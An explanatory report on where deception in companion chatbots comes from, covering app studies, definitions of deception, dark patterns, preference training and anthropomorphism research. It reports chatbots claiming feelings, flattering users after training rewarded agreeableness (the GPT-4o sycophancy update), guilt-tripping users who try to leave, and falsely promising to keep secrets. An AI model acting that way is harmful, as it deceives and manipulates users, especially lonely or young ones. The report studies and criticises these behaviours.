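# Where deception in companion chatbots comes from: product design, user beliefs and user vulnerability

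## What companion chatbots are and what counts as deceiving a user

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell apps solely for this purpose, the best known being Replika and Character.AI. General assistants also count when people use them this way, and they are gaining popularity for companionship, according to *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026). Many users come to hold false beliefs about the chatbot, such as that it has feelings or returns their affection. Researchers disagree about where those beliefs come from, and the answer affects who should address them.

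Suppose a user opens an app after three days away and types "I'm back". The chatbot replies, "I missed you! I kept thinking about your interview. How did it go?" Such replies are common. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, note that Replika's messages include claims to "love" and "miss" its users.

The mention of the interview is based on fact, since the user did talk about one and the app kept a record. But the software did not spend those three days thinking about the interview, and on the usual understanding of these systems, it did not long for the user's return. A user who takes the message at face value therefore believes something false. It is much harder to say who caused that belief. Nobody at the company wrote the sentence, and the user may have asked for an affectionate partner when setting up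 the app. Many people would also read the same words as fiction, without believing them.

### How a companion works

A companion chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text by predicting the next word across a very large amount of human writing. Developers then usually put the model through preference training, which adjusts it toward replies that people or automated judges rate higher. People write "I missed you" to each other after an absence, so the model's training text contains many examples of the line, and raters may well like it.

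The app is software built around this model. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model text, typically instructions describing a persona, some notes from earlier conversations and the latest messages, and the model returns a likely continuation in character. Between messages, the model does not run for this user unless the software starts it. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists text or voice, a "personality", and short-term or long-term memory as the parts that developers can configure. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls memory perhaps the most critical feature, because it provides the continuity that users need to build stories of long-term commitment, even virtual marriage.

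Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) give the most detailed picture of the app around the model in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*. They searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025, found 489 distinct apps that advertised AI companionship, and picked 30 to study closely: the ten with the most reviews, ten from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from everything below. One researcher then went through each app from sign-up to account deletion, sending a fixed script of nine messages. The researcher bought nothing and visited each app once, so the study may have missed paid features or features that appear after weeks of use.

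Of the 30 apps, 22 showed photorealistic human companions and 23 showed cartoon ones, with many offering both. On 16 apps, users could write companions and share them publicly. Another 13 offered one companion or a few, and usually let users choose little more than a name and some traits from a fixed list. The remaining app did not work well enough to classify. The persona behind a message like "I missed you" may therefore have been written by the company, the user, or a stranger who shared it.

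Some of a companion's words appear outside the chat. Brigham and colleagues received phone notifications that looked like messages from a companion asking them to come back. On two apps, when they tried to leave the conversation, they saw a plea in the companion's voice suggesting that it would be "cruel" to go. When they began to delete their Replika account, the screen showed the companion with crossed arms and the text "Is this the end?" A developer had to put that screen there, so the company can hardly attribute it to the model's unpredictability, as it can with a stray line in a conversation.

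Companies make money from companions mainly by charging users for extra access and features. On 19 of the 30 apps, users could pay for better or unlimited chat through a subscription or in-app currency. They could also spend in-app currency on generated images and clothes for the companion. Users could earn it by watching advertisements on six apps and by staying in the app on three; Anna AI Sweetheart gave one "gem" for every five minutes. Twelve apps had levels, including "intimacy" levels that rose with interaction and could unlock features such as asking for photos. EVA AI Girlfriend showed advertisements for its premium subscription as if the companion had sent them. The conversations are also valuable to companies. The policies of nine apps stated outright that user content would be used to train AI models, and those of fourteen had vaguer wording about improving the service. Ferrario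 and colleagues describe a general incentive for humanlike design, which can help a company meet its engagement and retention targets while users and institutions bear the resulting harm.

User counts are older and less precise than app counts. The figures that Pang and colleagues gathered for their 2026 paper mostly date from 2023 and 2024. Replika reported more than ten million registered users by 2023, about 40% of whom described their companion as a romantic partner or spouse. Character.AI drew over 20 million monthly visits in October 2024, with reported use averaging more than an hour a day. Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2014 and later spun off, has reportedly reached over 660 million users. These numbers measure different things. A registered account may have been idle for years, one person can make many visits in a month, and none of the figures cover people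 who treat ChatGPT as a friend. They show that companion chatbots have many millions of users, but are too rough for a much more precise estimate. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports that earlier research on why people use them points first to loneliness, isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships, and also to curiosity and a wish for low-stakes company.

### ELIZA

People held false beliefs about chatbots before the companion industry existed. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that simulated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and returned a stock phrase or the person's own words turned into a question. It did not learn, it had no lasting memory or avatar, and nobody sold subscriptions to it. Weizenbaum expected people to see through such a simple script, but Pang and colleagues recount that users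 readily credited it with deep understanding and empathy, which horrified him.

The illusion is hard to blame entirely on today's companies, because ELIZA produced it without any of their techniques. But design may still have contributed. Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a therapist, someone whose job is to listen and understand, and the same phrases might have moved nobody if the program had been presented as a railway timetable.

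This report distinguishes anthropomorphism, which is a user's attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, from humanlike design, which is the features of a product that resemble a person. Babel and colleagues make the same distinction between what people attribute to machines and what machines possess. People can anthropomorphize a product that has hardly any humanlike design, as when they name a robot vacuum cleaner.

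### Three definitions of deception

Whether "I missed you" deceives the user depends on what deceiving is, and here the definitions part ways.

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, takes this definition from James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For the reply in the example to count as deception, someone must have known that the companion misses nobody and wanted the user to think otherwise. That person could be a product manager. If the manager wrote into the persona instructions that returning users must hear how much the companion missed them, and hoped that they would believe it and return more often, then the manager deceived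 the user by means of the chatbot. The manager would not have deceived the user if they had asked only for a warm tone, or if the line had come out of training without anyone asking for it. In the latter case, the only candidate left is the model itself, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, points out that it is highly controversial whether present-day AI systems have beliefs or intentions at all.

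Berger tries to keep the traditional idea of deception by weakening what counts as a mental state. A "g-belief" or "g-desire" is any internal state that plays the right part in guiding behaviour, so even a thermostat has a very limited one. A system strategically deceives a person if its behaviour causes a false belief, it g-believes the opposite, it g-desires that the person hold the false belief, and it g-believes that the behaviour will bring this about. For a companion chatbot that says it missed the user, that would mean finding a state inside the model that functions as a record of not having missed them, and another that steers its output toward making them believe it did. A model could produce the same words without either state, just by continuing an affectionate script.

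Other definitions ignore the deceiver's state of mind and consider the effect on the person addressed. Under the simplest, which Tarsney describes as objective, speech is deceptive when it leads the addressee to believe something false or contrary to the available evidence. A reply that convinces a user that the companion missed them is therefore deceptive, regardless of who wrote it or why. Babel and colleagues reason similarly when they count humanlike design as deception whether or not the designer intended to deceive, although elsewhere in the same paper they define deception as a deliberate act. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whom Berger discusses, adds the condition that the behaviour must occur because the false belief is useful to the system's goals, where "goals" is only a convenient way of predicting what the system will do. A companion could meet this condition without anyone intending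 to deceive, if users rated such replies higher when they believed them and preference training then made the replies more frequent.

Defining deception by its effects on users requires deciding what is false. This is easy when a chatbot claims to have a therapist's licence, but judging "I missed you" requires a position on whether machines have feelings, and even firm critics hesitate to take one. Babel and colleagues write that a machine at present cannot have emotions or intentions, but state in a footnote that they remain agnostic about AI sentience.

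Tarsney's own definition avoids the problem by using each person's judgment as the standard. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think it over, but she is not assumed to reason well.

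Probabilities make the definition exact. Let *p* be the probability that the user gives to "this companion misses me when I am away", and let *q* be the probability that she would endorse after reading up on how companions work and reflecting on it. A message is deceptive if it tends to push *p* further from *q*. Suppose she starts at 0.20, would settle at 0.05 under semi-ideal conditions, and after a month of affectionate greetings stands at 0.50. The gap has grown from 0.15 to 0.45. For questions with more than two answers Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Applied to the same numbers, it rises from about 0.09 to about 0.49:

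D(*q* ‖ *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Under this definition, a companion's message can be literally true and still deceive. "I remember your interview" is accurate in the sense that a record exists, but it can suggest that someone was thinking about the user. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* lists the phrase "I remember" among the design choices that make chatbots seem social. A message can also be deceptive even if one sceptical user isn't misled by it, because the definition concerns what the message tends to do. More oddly, if a well-informed and reflective user would conclude that her companion probably does miss her, a message that moves her toward that belief does not deceive her, even if she is wrong. Tarsney accepts such verdicts because a standard based on what people ought to believe would leave developers or regulators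 to decide that for them.

Researchers could also apply the definition in an experiment by recording what people believe before using the system, what they believe afterward, and what they endorse once they have had the relevant information and time to consider it. Tarsney estimates that evaluating even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, and thinks it unrealistic at scale. Tarsney also defines a "statement" as linguistic output, which excludes some companion features, such as an image of crossed arms on a deletion screen. It seems natural to extend the test to pictures, voices and the timing of notifications, but that would make the experiment even larger.

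### Five false beliefs

"The user was deceived" can mean quite different things, depending on what the user believes. Five beliefs come up again and again.

1. The chatbot is a human. Some designs invite this belief. Brigham and colleagues found an app, Virtual Girl, that displayed a distance to each companion ("24.9km" away), as dating apps do for real people. Fourteen of their 30 apps carried a visible notice about AI, and only two kept it in view throughout the chat.
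2. The chatbot has feelings. "I missed you" belongs here. Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* describes research in which some Replika users felt obliged to look after the bot or appease it, as though it had needs.
3. The chatbot cares about this user in particular. A being could have feelings and be indifferent to the person in front of it, so this belief goes further than the last one. The app ChatReal advertised it directly: "AI that feels real, because it cares".
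4. The chatbot has abilities or credentials that it lacks. The Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025) discusses what follows when people take such systems for friends or therapists. Of the apps that Brigham and colleagues tried, only Replika displayed a warning that the companion cannot give medical advice.
5. The chatbot serves only the user's interests. The subscription offers on EVA AI Girlfriend, with the companion as apparent sender, are hard to square with this.

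A person can hold any of these beliefs without the others. Someone may know that the companion is software and still believe that it cares, and someone who doesn't believe machines have feelings may never have wondered who profits from the conversation. The beliefs also differ in how easily anyone can check them. Whether a human is typing, whether the therapist has a licence and whether the company gains from longer sessions are ordinary questions of fact. Whether the companion has feelings is contested, and so is whether it cares, if caring requires feeling something.

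Brigham and colleagues cite work from the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers report on their own jobs, suggesting that people may help generate and moderate some companion chatbot conversations. A user who feels safe because they think only a machine is reading may therefore be mistaken.

### Exposure, internalisation and vulnerability

G. Y. Y. Wu's *Silicon Love* (2025) is a short conference paper on artificial companions. According to Babel and colleagues' summary, it attributes deception to three factors: the user's exposure to deceptive design features, internalisation of a false state of the world, and vulnerability.

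A deceptive design feature is any part of the product, such as its wording or notifications, that tends to produce a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it to. Exposure is how often the user meets such features. In the example, this includes the greeting after three days and every similar greeting before it. Internalisation is the step from reading "I missed you" to believing it and acting on it, perhaps by apologising for the absence or cutting short an evening with friends so that the companion will not be lonely. Vulnerability is a trait, condition or situation that makes a person more likely to be deceived, or more harmed when deceived. Recent bereavement or being thirteen might make someone vulnerable.

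Each factor requires different evidence. Researchers can study exposure without contacting users, by examining apps or chat logs, as Brigham and colleagues did. Their counts don't measure what users believed, and the researchers call for studies of how users perceive these designs. To study internalisation, researchers have to ask users what they believe or observe what they do. They need to measure vulnerability before a person starts using the companion. Otherwise, if they find that heavy users are lonely, they cannot tell whether loneliness led those users to the companion or increased as they used it.

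The summary leaves open how the three factors combine. If deception requires all three, then a healthy, contented adult who believes the companion missed them has not been deceived, which seems wrong. If vulnerability only makes internalisation more likely or the resulting harm worse, that adult has been deceived, and vulnerability explains who suffers most but is not part of the definition of deception. The second reading fits ELIZA better, since nothing suggests that Weizenbaum's users were especially vulnerable.

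Four views of companion chatbots differ over where the deception lies. The first is that the product's design deceives users, either through its humanlike features or through dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interests by misleading or pressuring them. The second is that users supply the illusion themselves, much as ELIZA's users did. This view draws on what Simone Natale calls banal deception, an everyday illusion that is built into how a medium works and that users help to sustain. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. The third view is that most users are not deceived, because they know what they are talking to and take "I missed you" as play or comfort. The fourth is that deception depends on how vulnerable the user is, so the same greeting can leave one person's beliefs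 unchanged but mislead another who is lonelier, younger or unwell.

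## The view that the product's design deceives

People respond socially to anything that behaves like a person, even when they know it is a machine, and designers know this. Critics who blame the product therefore argue that if a company builds a companion that keeps triggering this response, and users come to believe that it cares about them, the company has caused the false belief and ought to fix it.

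### Dishonest anthropomorphism

The argument took shape in writing about household robots. In *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues asked how such robots could harm people's privacy and what designers could do about it. The philosopher John Danaher retells one of their examples in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), in which a robot appears to look away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. Because people who avert their eyes aren't looking, the person automatically assumes the same of the robot, but its designer has built it to keep watching.

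Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger built on this example in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), a taxonomy of "dishonest anthropomorphism". As Danaher summarises their argument, humanlike features automatically put people in the habit of treating the machine as human, so they expect it to have human abilities and limits. But a machine may have abilities that no human has, such as seeing in infrared, and people who don't expect these won't protect themselves. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and where their resemblance to a person ends.

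A companion chatbot can mislead users about who will see what they tell it. Someone who tells a friend a secret expects only that friend to know it. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) reports that when researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, told Meta's chatbot they had a secret, it replied that the secret was "safe with me". Asked to promise, it added, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". The paper points out that company staff may routinely read chat logs. This makes the promise misleading, whether or not the chatbot has feelings.

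Other critics care mainly about feelings. Danaher cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who objects to robots that cry or express concern because they trick people into thinking the relationship is mutual. Monti et al. (2026) raise the same worry about Replika and suggest that its highly humanlike design may strengthen the impression that a chatbot can return affection.

*Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) defines "emotional plausibility" as the quality of a reply that feels attuned to the user. "Emotional truth" is the user's steady recognition that the system feels nothing, though it may still be useful. When a chatbot is designed to give emotionally plausible replies and the user lacks this recognition, Bhat and Long call the result "affective misinformation". They draw on the media scholars Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, who argue that emotionally expressive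 media shape what people feel and thereby what they believe and trust. Bhat and Long's definition makes deception depend partly on what the user recognises, so examining the product alone cannot establish it.

### CDT's 37 dark patterns

Joshi and colleagues published their taxonomy for CDT in May 2026. They collected dark patterns that earlier researchers had described in websites, games, robots and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. They sorted the resulting 37 patterns into five groups: exploitation of users' data, misleading information, tactics that prolong use, false social and emotional connection, and pressure to spend money.

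The group on false social and emotional connection is most relevant to companions. Its broadest pattern is "playacting", in which a chatbot pretends to have experiences or feelings. A companion may discuss a film it "watched", or sound disappointed when the user wants to leave. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many chatbot interactions count as playacting and that some users want it, but they object to companies making it the default. One company, Kindroid, has gone beyond the chat by creating social media accounts for its companions, where premium users can post in the companion's name.

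"Sycophancy" means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, such as affirming a clearly disproved conspiracy theory. It can strengthen an emotional bond because people tend to like those who agree with them. "Cuteness of companions" refers to looks that encourage attachment. The paper's examples are the glamorous, sexualised default characters of Kindroid and xAI.

A chatbot may also use guilt or shame to influence a decision, as when companions begged Brigham and colleagues not to leave. The report lists this as "agents playing on emotions" and "confirm-shaming". De Freitas and colleagues have measured how often companions do it when users say goodbye. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) call tricks of this general kind "relationship-based deceptive patterns".

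The last two patterns in the group are more speculative. In one, a chatbot tailors its emotional appeals to what has worked on a user before, perhaps by mentioning her past loneliness to keep her talking. In the other, a company exploits users' vulnerable moments, for example by showing them advertisements when their self-esteem is low. Joshi and colleagues say they have no evidence that companies do the latter.

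Patterns from the other groups can also produce false beliefs about companions. On download, Replika described itself as "a companion that truly cares". It also advertised that "millions have already met their AI soulmates". The smaller text gave only the number of people who had joined, ten million, which doesn't show how many had found a soulmate. Joshi and colleagues class the first claim as unrealistic product presentation and the second as fake social proof.

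The list of 37 patterns is weak evidence of how common they are in chatbots, because it draws on patterns from other technologies that could carry over and includes some that nobody has yet observed in a chatbot. Some of the patterns also don't deceive. Replika, for example, rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, which may keep them in the app longer than they intended without giving them a false belief. Joshi and colleagues define dark patterns as "deceptive or manipulative" and stress that these designs can influence people who know they are talking to software. Critics of companion apps often treat deception and manipulation as the same thing, although a user can recognize a guilt trip and still give in to it.

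### The business motive

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, explain why a company might want such features. They draw on the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant, who used "cruel optimism" to mean attachment to something that promises happiness but gets in the way of it. A lonely person turns to a companion chatbot for relief, and the company earns more if that person stays, talks more and pays for extras. The company can therefore profit from prolonging the loneliness it offers to cure, which Muldoon and Parke call the "engagement–wellbeing paradox".

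The investment firm Ark Invest estimates that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use through subscriptions, and that social-media-style advertising could raise this fivefold. At either rate, revenue grows with hours of use. A user who talks for an hour every day brings in about $11 a year at $0.03 per hour and about $55 at $0.15.

Muldoon and Parke also concede that companions may relieve loneliness cheaply, and that the interests of companies and users partly coincide, since people will pay for a service they value. They say the harmful cycle does not affect everyone. They argue from theory and do not test whether features that raise retention lower wellbeing. Evidence of a motive is also weaker than evidence of a decision, since affectionate goodbyes could make money even if a particular goodbye exists for another reason.

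### Features that someone chose

Some features plainly reflect a company's decision, most obviously when it presents a companion as loving or caring. Replika marketed "the AI companion who cares", and its competitor Nomi marketed "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul". The companies chose these slogans, not a language model. If a user later believes that her companion cares about her, she believes what the company advertised.

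Charging for intimacy also requires planning, because somebody has to decide what to lock and how much to charge. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024) reports that users of the app could pay to upgrade their relationship status to "Romantic Partner", which unlocked new topics and voice calls. Muldoon and Parke describe users who received unsolicited voice messages that they could hear only if they paid. The accompanying text read, "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time". Replika also sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require a subscription. Joshi and colleagues take that example from a complaint about the company's marketing and design that the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP, 2025) and two partner organisations filed with the US Federal Trade Commission. Users are more likely to pay for such messages if they think the companion wanted to send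 them.

Staged typing is a less clear case of deception. In early 2025, Bhat and Long audited ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Character.AI and Replika, with one of them giving each the same ten prompts. They object to replies that appear gradually, as if someone were typing, because users may take the pace as a sign of thought. They say the full reply is usually ready almost at once, which makes the animation unnecessary. But language models produce text piece by piece, so an app that shows each piece as it arrives is not staging anything. The criticism fits better when the software holds back a finished message or displays moving dots for effect. Bhat and Long suggest a setting to turn the animation off, or a line explaining that the app shows replies slowly "to feel more conversational".

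Bhat and Long's audit also found warm language and references to past conversations. Claude told a user who disclosed loneliness "I'm here for you" and "you matter", and a Character.AI persona accepted a proposal to start dating. The audit consists of sixty exchanges recorded by one person, which is enough to show that these features exist. Bhat and Long say explicitly that it does not establish what the features cause users to believe.

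### Features that nobody ordered

A model can learn to claim feelings and to flatter from ordinary training, so not every affectionate line results from a company's decision.

The model first learned to continue text written by people. When a conversation is between an affectionate partner and someone saying good night, "I'll miss you" is a likely next line, whether or not the model feels anything. Even a short instruction to be warm can make the model more likely to write such lines, though the instruction never mentions missing anyone.

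Preference training can then make an occasional line habitual. Developers show raters two replies to the same message and record which they prefer. From many such choices they train a second program, called a reward model, to give each reply a score *r*. In the standard version, the scores are meant to satisfy

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose that raters choose "Good night, I'll miss you" over a plain "Good night, sleep well" 60% of the time. The warmer reply then has a score about 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Next, the developers adjust the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training fully succeeds, the new probability of a reply *y* is

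new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1, and suppose these are the only two replies and that the original model gave the warm one a tenth of the time. Its odds rise about 58-fold, from 1 to 9 to roughly 6.4 to 1, so the trained model says "I'll miss you" on about 86% of nights. Real training is messier than this, but the example shows how a mild preference among raters can become a chatbot's usual behaviour. The raters may simply have liked the tone. Nothing in their choice records whether they thought the sentence was true.

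Flattery can arise in the same way, because people often prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

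According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI made this assessment afterwards and did not publish an experiment that isolated the cause.

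As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody at the company asked for a model that flatters users, but people there did decide to reward it for pleasing them. Before the release, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, but its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so it went ahead. A company may therefore not intend a particular line from its chatbot, even though it deliberately chose the training that made the line likely. Once the company learns what its model is doing, leaving the model unchanged is also a decision.

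The episode concerned flattery and bad advice, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots' claims to have feelings. Joshi and colleagues offer a broader reason to hold companies responsible. They accept that dark patterns in chatbots can emerge from a model's behaviour without any designer intending to deceive, and that attempts to remove them sometimes fail. However, the patterns differ between platforms, which suggests to them that design choices often underlie them. Tech Policy Press goes further, arguing that every chatbot could be less humanlike by default without necessarily losing what makes it useful.

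### Four levels of anthropomorphic deception

Babel and colleagues propose four levels for describing how humanlike designers can make a chatbot, based on what the system claims about itself. "Humanlikeness" covers human features such as a face, a voice or conversational language. "Agency" means acting independently toward goals. "Selfhood" means having a lasting identity with emotions, desires or beliefs. Each claim includes the ones before it, so a system that claims selfhood also claims agency and humanlikeness.

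Applied to a user who types "good night", the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the system claims | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing humanlike | "Session saved, 23:10." |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with a reminder that it is a machine | "Good night, sleep well! I'm just a program, so nobody will be waiting up." |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, with no correction | "Good night! I'll plan some interview questions for us to practise tomorrow." |
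| 3: explicit | Selfhood as well | "Good night, love. I'll miss you. It gets lonely here without you." |

A chatbot that gave the first reply would make a poor companion, and even a brief message in ordinary language has something human about it. Babel and colleagues admit that designers can hardly avoid humanlike communication entirely. They still call Level 1 deception, but a system at this level tries to correct the impression it creates. They think this level should be standard for most applications.

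The Level 2 reply leaves the user to infer that something will be thinking about her interview overnight. Whether she is wrong depends partly on the software. The sentence is a fair description if the app runs the model at midnight to prepare questions, but no plan exists if the model only produced a friendly sign-off. The levels sort messages by their claims, so a designer would have to check separately whether those claims are true.

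In the Level 3 reply, the companion tells the user that it has feelings and will suffer while she is away. Babel and colleagues place Replika at this level. They consider an artificial companion's claims to selfhood lies at present, and mention that such claims may already conflict with European law.

They also discuss an experiment in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one condition, the robot cited its computer vision system. In another, it said it would be happy if the participant used its guess. This second appeal, which Babel and colleagues put close to Level 3, was significantly more persuasive. So a claim of feeling can change what people do, at least when little is at stake, though the result doesn't show that participants believed the robot could be happy.

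Under the framework, a product that claims selfhood can return to Level 1 by taking the claim back, which gives odd results. Babel and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that announces "I love to vacuum!" and then adds that it was kidding and cannot really love things. By the same rule, a companion could say "I'll miss you" every night and stay at Level 1 as long as it always took the words back. Only research on users can settle whether they would take the correction as seriously as the affection, and the framework, which Babel and colleagues call a preliminary draft, has not been tested that way.

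Babel and colleagues would allow Level 2 deception where there is a strong reason, such as helping children learn or encouraging exercise, and Level 3 deception only in rare cases where it is absolutely necessary. Their examples are a system that tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die", and one that says it will be very upset if a chemotherapy patient skips her medication. They consider it debatable whether the relief from loneliness that Replika offers outweighs the risks of attachment and addiction.

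At every level they require consent, obtained through a conversation that takes the user through realistic scenarios, because a clause in a user agreement would not be enough. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the deception it is supposed to permit. A user who has discussed in detail that the companion will say it misses her, and that it cannot miss anyone, knows the words are fiction, much like someone who buys a novel. There is little deception left to justify unless she still believes the words months later, in which case her consent no longer holds.

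### Objections

Critics of this view say it undervalues what humanlike design does for people. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) warns against relying too much on cautionary stories and treats humanlike cues as something designers can use well or badly. Critics of companion apps mostly acknowledge these benefits. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which chatbots reduced loneliness and other research in which extensive use increased it. Bhat and Long accept that emotionally fluent replies may help people who are lonely, anxious or have difficulty communicating.

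They answer that users can have warmth without the false belief, and that occasional reminders are worth the discomfort. Philosophy News' *The Precautionary Approach to AI* similarly argues that a chatbot should have only the humanlike qualities it needs to work, so it may be pleasant but should not claim to be anyone's friend. This is easier for a scheduling assistant than for a companion, whose function is friendship. Babel and colleagues acknowledge research that casts doubt on whether a robot can be an effective companion while being open about its lack of agency. If it can't, designers must choose between comfort and candour. Comforting users with a false claim would still deceive them, though the benefit would count toward excusing it.

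A second objection is that deception, as traditionally defined, requires intent, so a chatbot that learned to say "I'll miss you" from human text and raters' preferences is at most a misleading product. Danaher thinks this definition suits robots badly, because people may be deceived about whether robots have intentions. He looks instead at whose purposes a misleading signal serves, and these can often be traced to designers and manufacturers. Babel and colleagues accuse some designers of a "sin of omission" for treating humanlike features as a pleasant extra.

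Much of this disagreement is about the word "deception". If a companion chatbot says it will be lonely and a user leaves her friends early because of it, she loses the evening whether a product manager wrote the line or training produced it, and the company can remove the line in either case. Intent matters more for blame. Grossman (2018) reports in *Block that metaphor* that when Leong and Selinger's draft was discussed at a privacy law conference that year, one suggestion was to focus on abuse rather than dishonesty. Critics could then object to a harmful design without first proving what its makers intended. They would also have to say which designs are abusive, since all user design tries to steer people somewhat.

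The strongest objection is that humanlike cues may work without false beliefs. Danaher reports Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel's argument that emotional cues help two parties coordinate, and that people react to them immediately, without first forming a theory about what the other party feels. A user might smile at "I'll miss you" from a chatbot just as she would at the same line in a film. If so, a reviewer who finds the line in an app has not yet shown that it deceives anyone.

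Danaher reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing signals that suggest a capacity the machine lacks, such as affection, from signals that hide one it has. He argues that the first kind is mostly not a worrying form of deception, because people also attribute feelings to each other on the basis of consistent outward behaviour. The second kind, such as a robot looking away while its camera keeps recording, he calls betrayal, and he wants special protections against it. Many critics of companions would reject his leniency about affection, since a company can produce the behaviour on demand and charge for it. But his distinction shows that the case against the product is strongest where it hides what it can do. "I'll miss you" misleads only users who take it literally, and perhaps not even them if Danaher is right, whereas "Won't tell a soul" falsely reassures a user about who can read her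 messages and may affect what she decides to confide.

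## The view that users' own minds supply the illusion

On this view, false beliefs about companion chatbots come mainly from ordinary human psychology. Kara notes in a post for the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich that adults name their cars and apologise to robot vacuum cleaners for stepping on them. A program that answers in fluent sentences will probably prompt much stronger reactions. Even if a company removed every manipulative feature from its companion chatbot, some users might still think the chatbot cared about them.

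### Computers as social actors

The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University in the 1990s. They took findings about how people treat each other, replaced one person with a computer, and tested whether the findings still held. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of an author who phones a reader to ask what she thought of his book. She will probably be kinder than if a stranger had asked.

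Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people show computers the courtesy they show each other. Thirty participants did a task on a text-based computer and then answered questions about how well it had performed. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more highly than those who answered on an identical computer or on paper, as if to avoid offending it.

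Other experiments in the series had similar results. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), a study with 48 participants, Nass, Moon and colleagues found that a few simple cues were enough to give a computer a "personality", and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human personality. Nass also had computers praise or criticise people's problem-solving at random. People liked the flattering computers more and rated them more helpful.

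These experiments measured behaviour and did not test what participants believed. Someone can be polite to a computer out of habit without thinking that it has feelings, and researchers in this tradition stress that people apply social norms to machines they know are not human. The results therefore support the view's claim that a social response needs very little humanlike design, but they do not show that the response turns into a false belief.

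Later researchers have also had trouble finding the effect. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) ran a version of the politeness study with robots, and their data did not support the hypothesis. Heyselaar (2023) states the conclusion in the title, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, where CASA stands for "computers are social actors". *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, but older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51.

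One explanation for the failed replications is that people stop treating a technology socially once they have grown up with it. If so, users might get used to companion chatbots too. But companion chatbots hold conversations and tell users they missed them, which desktop computers did not do, so the computers' loss of social effect is weak evidence about chatbots. The failed replications are stronger evidence against the idea that the social response is a fixed reflex, because familiarity would not change such a reflex.

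### Three reasons to see a person

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise and why some do it more than others. The factors are the knowledge about agents that comes most easily to mind, the wish to understand and predict things, and the wish for company. Seven of the 22 papers in Ferrario and colleagues' review of chatbot ethics rely on this theory, while twelve name no theory.

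People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things. A user who reads "I missed you" knows what missing someone is like, but she probably knows much less about how a language model picks its next word. She therefore interprets the message in human terms first, and needs effort and technical knowledge to correct that interpretation. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of chatbots that encourage exercise, adds that explaining a chatbot in human terms can feel more reassuring than trying to understand an opaque computation.

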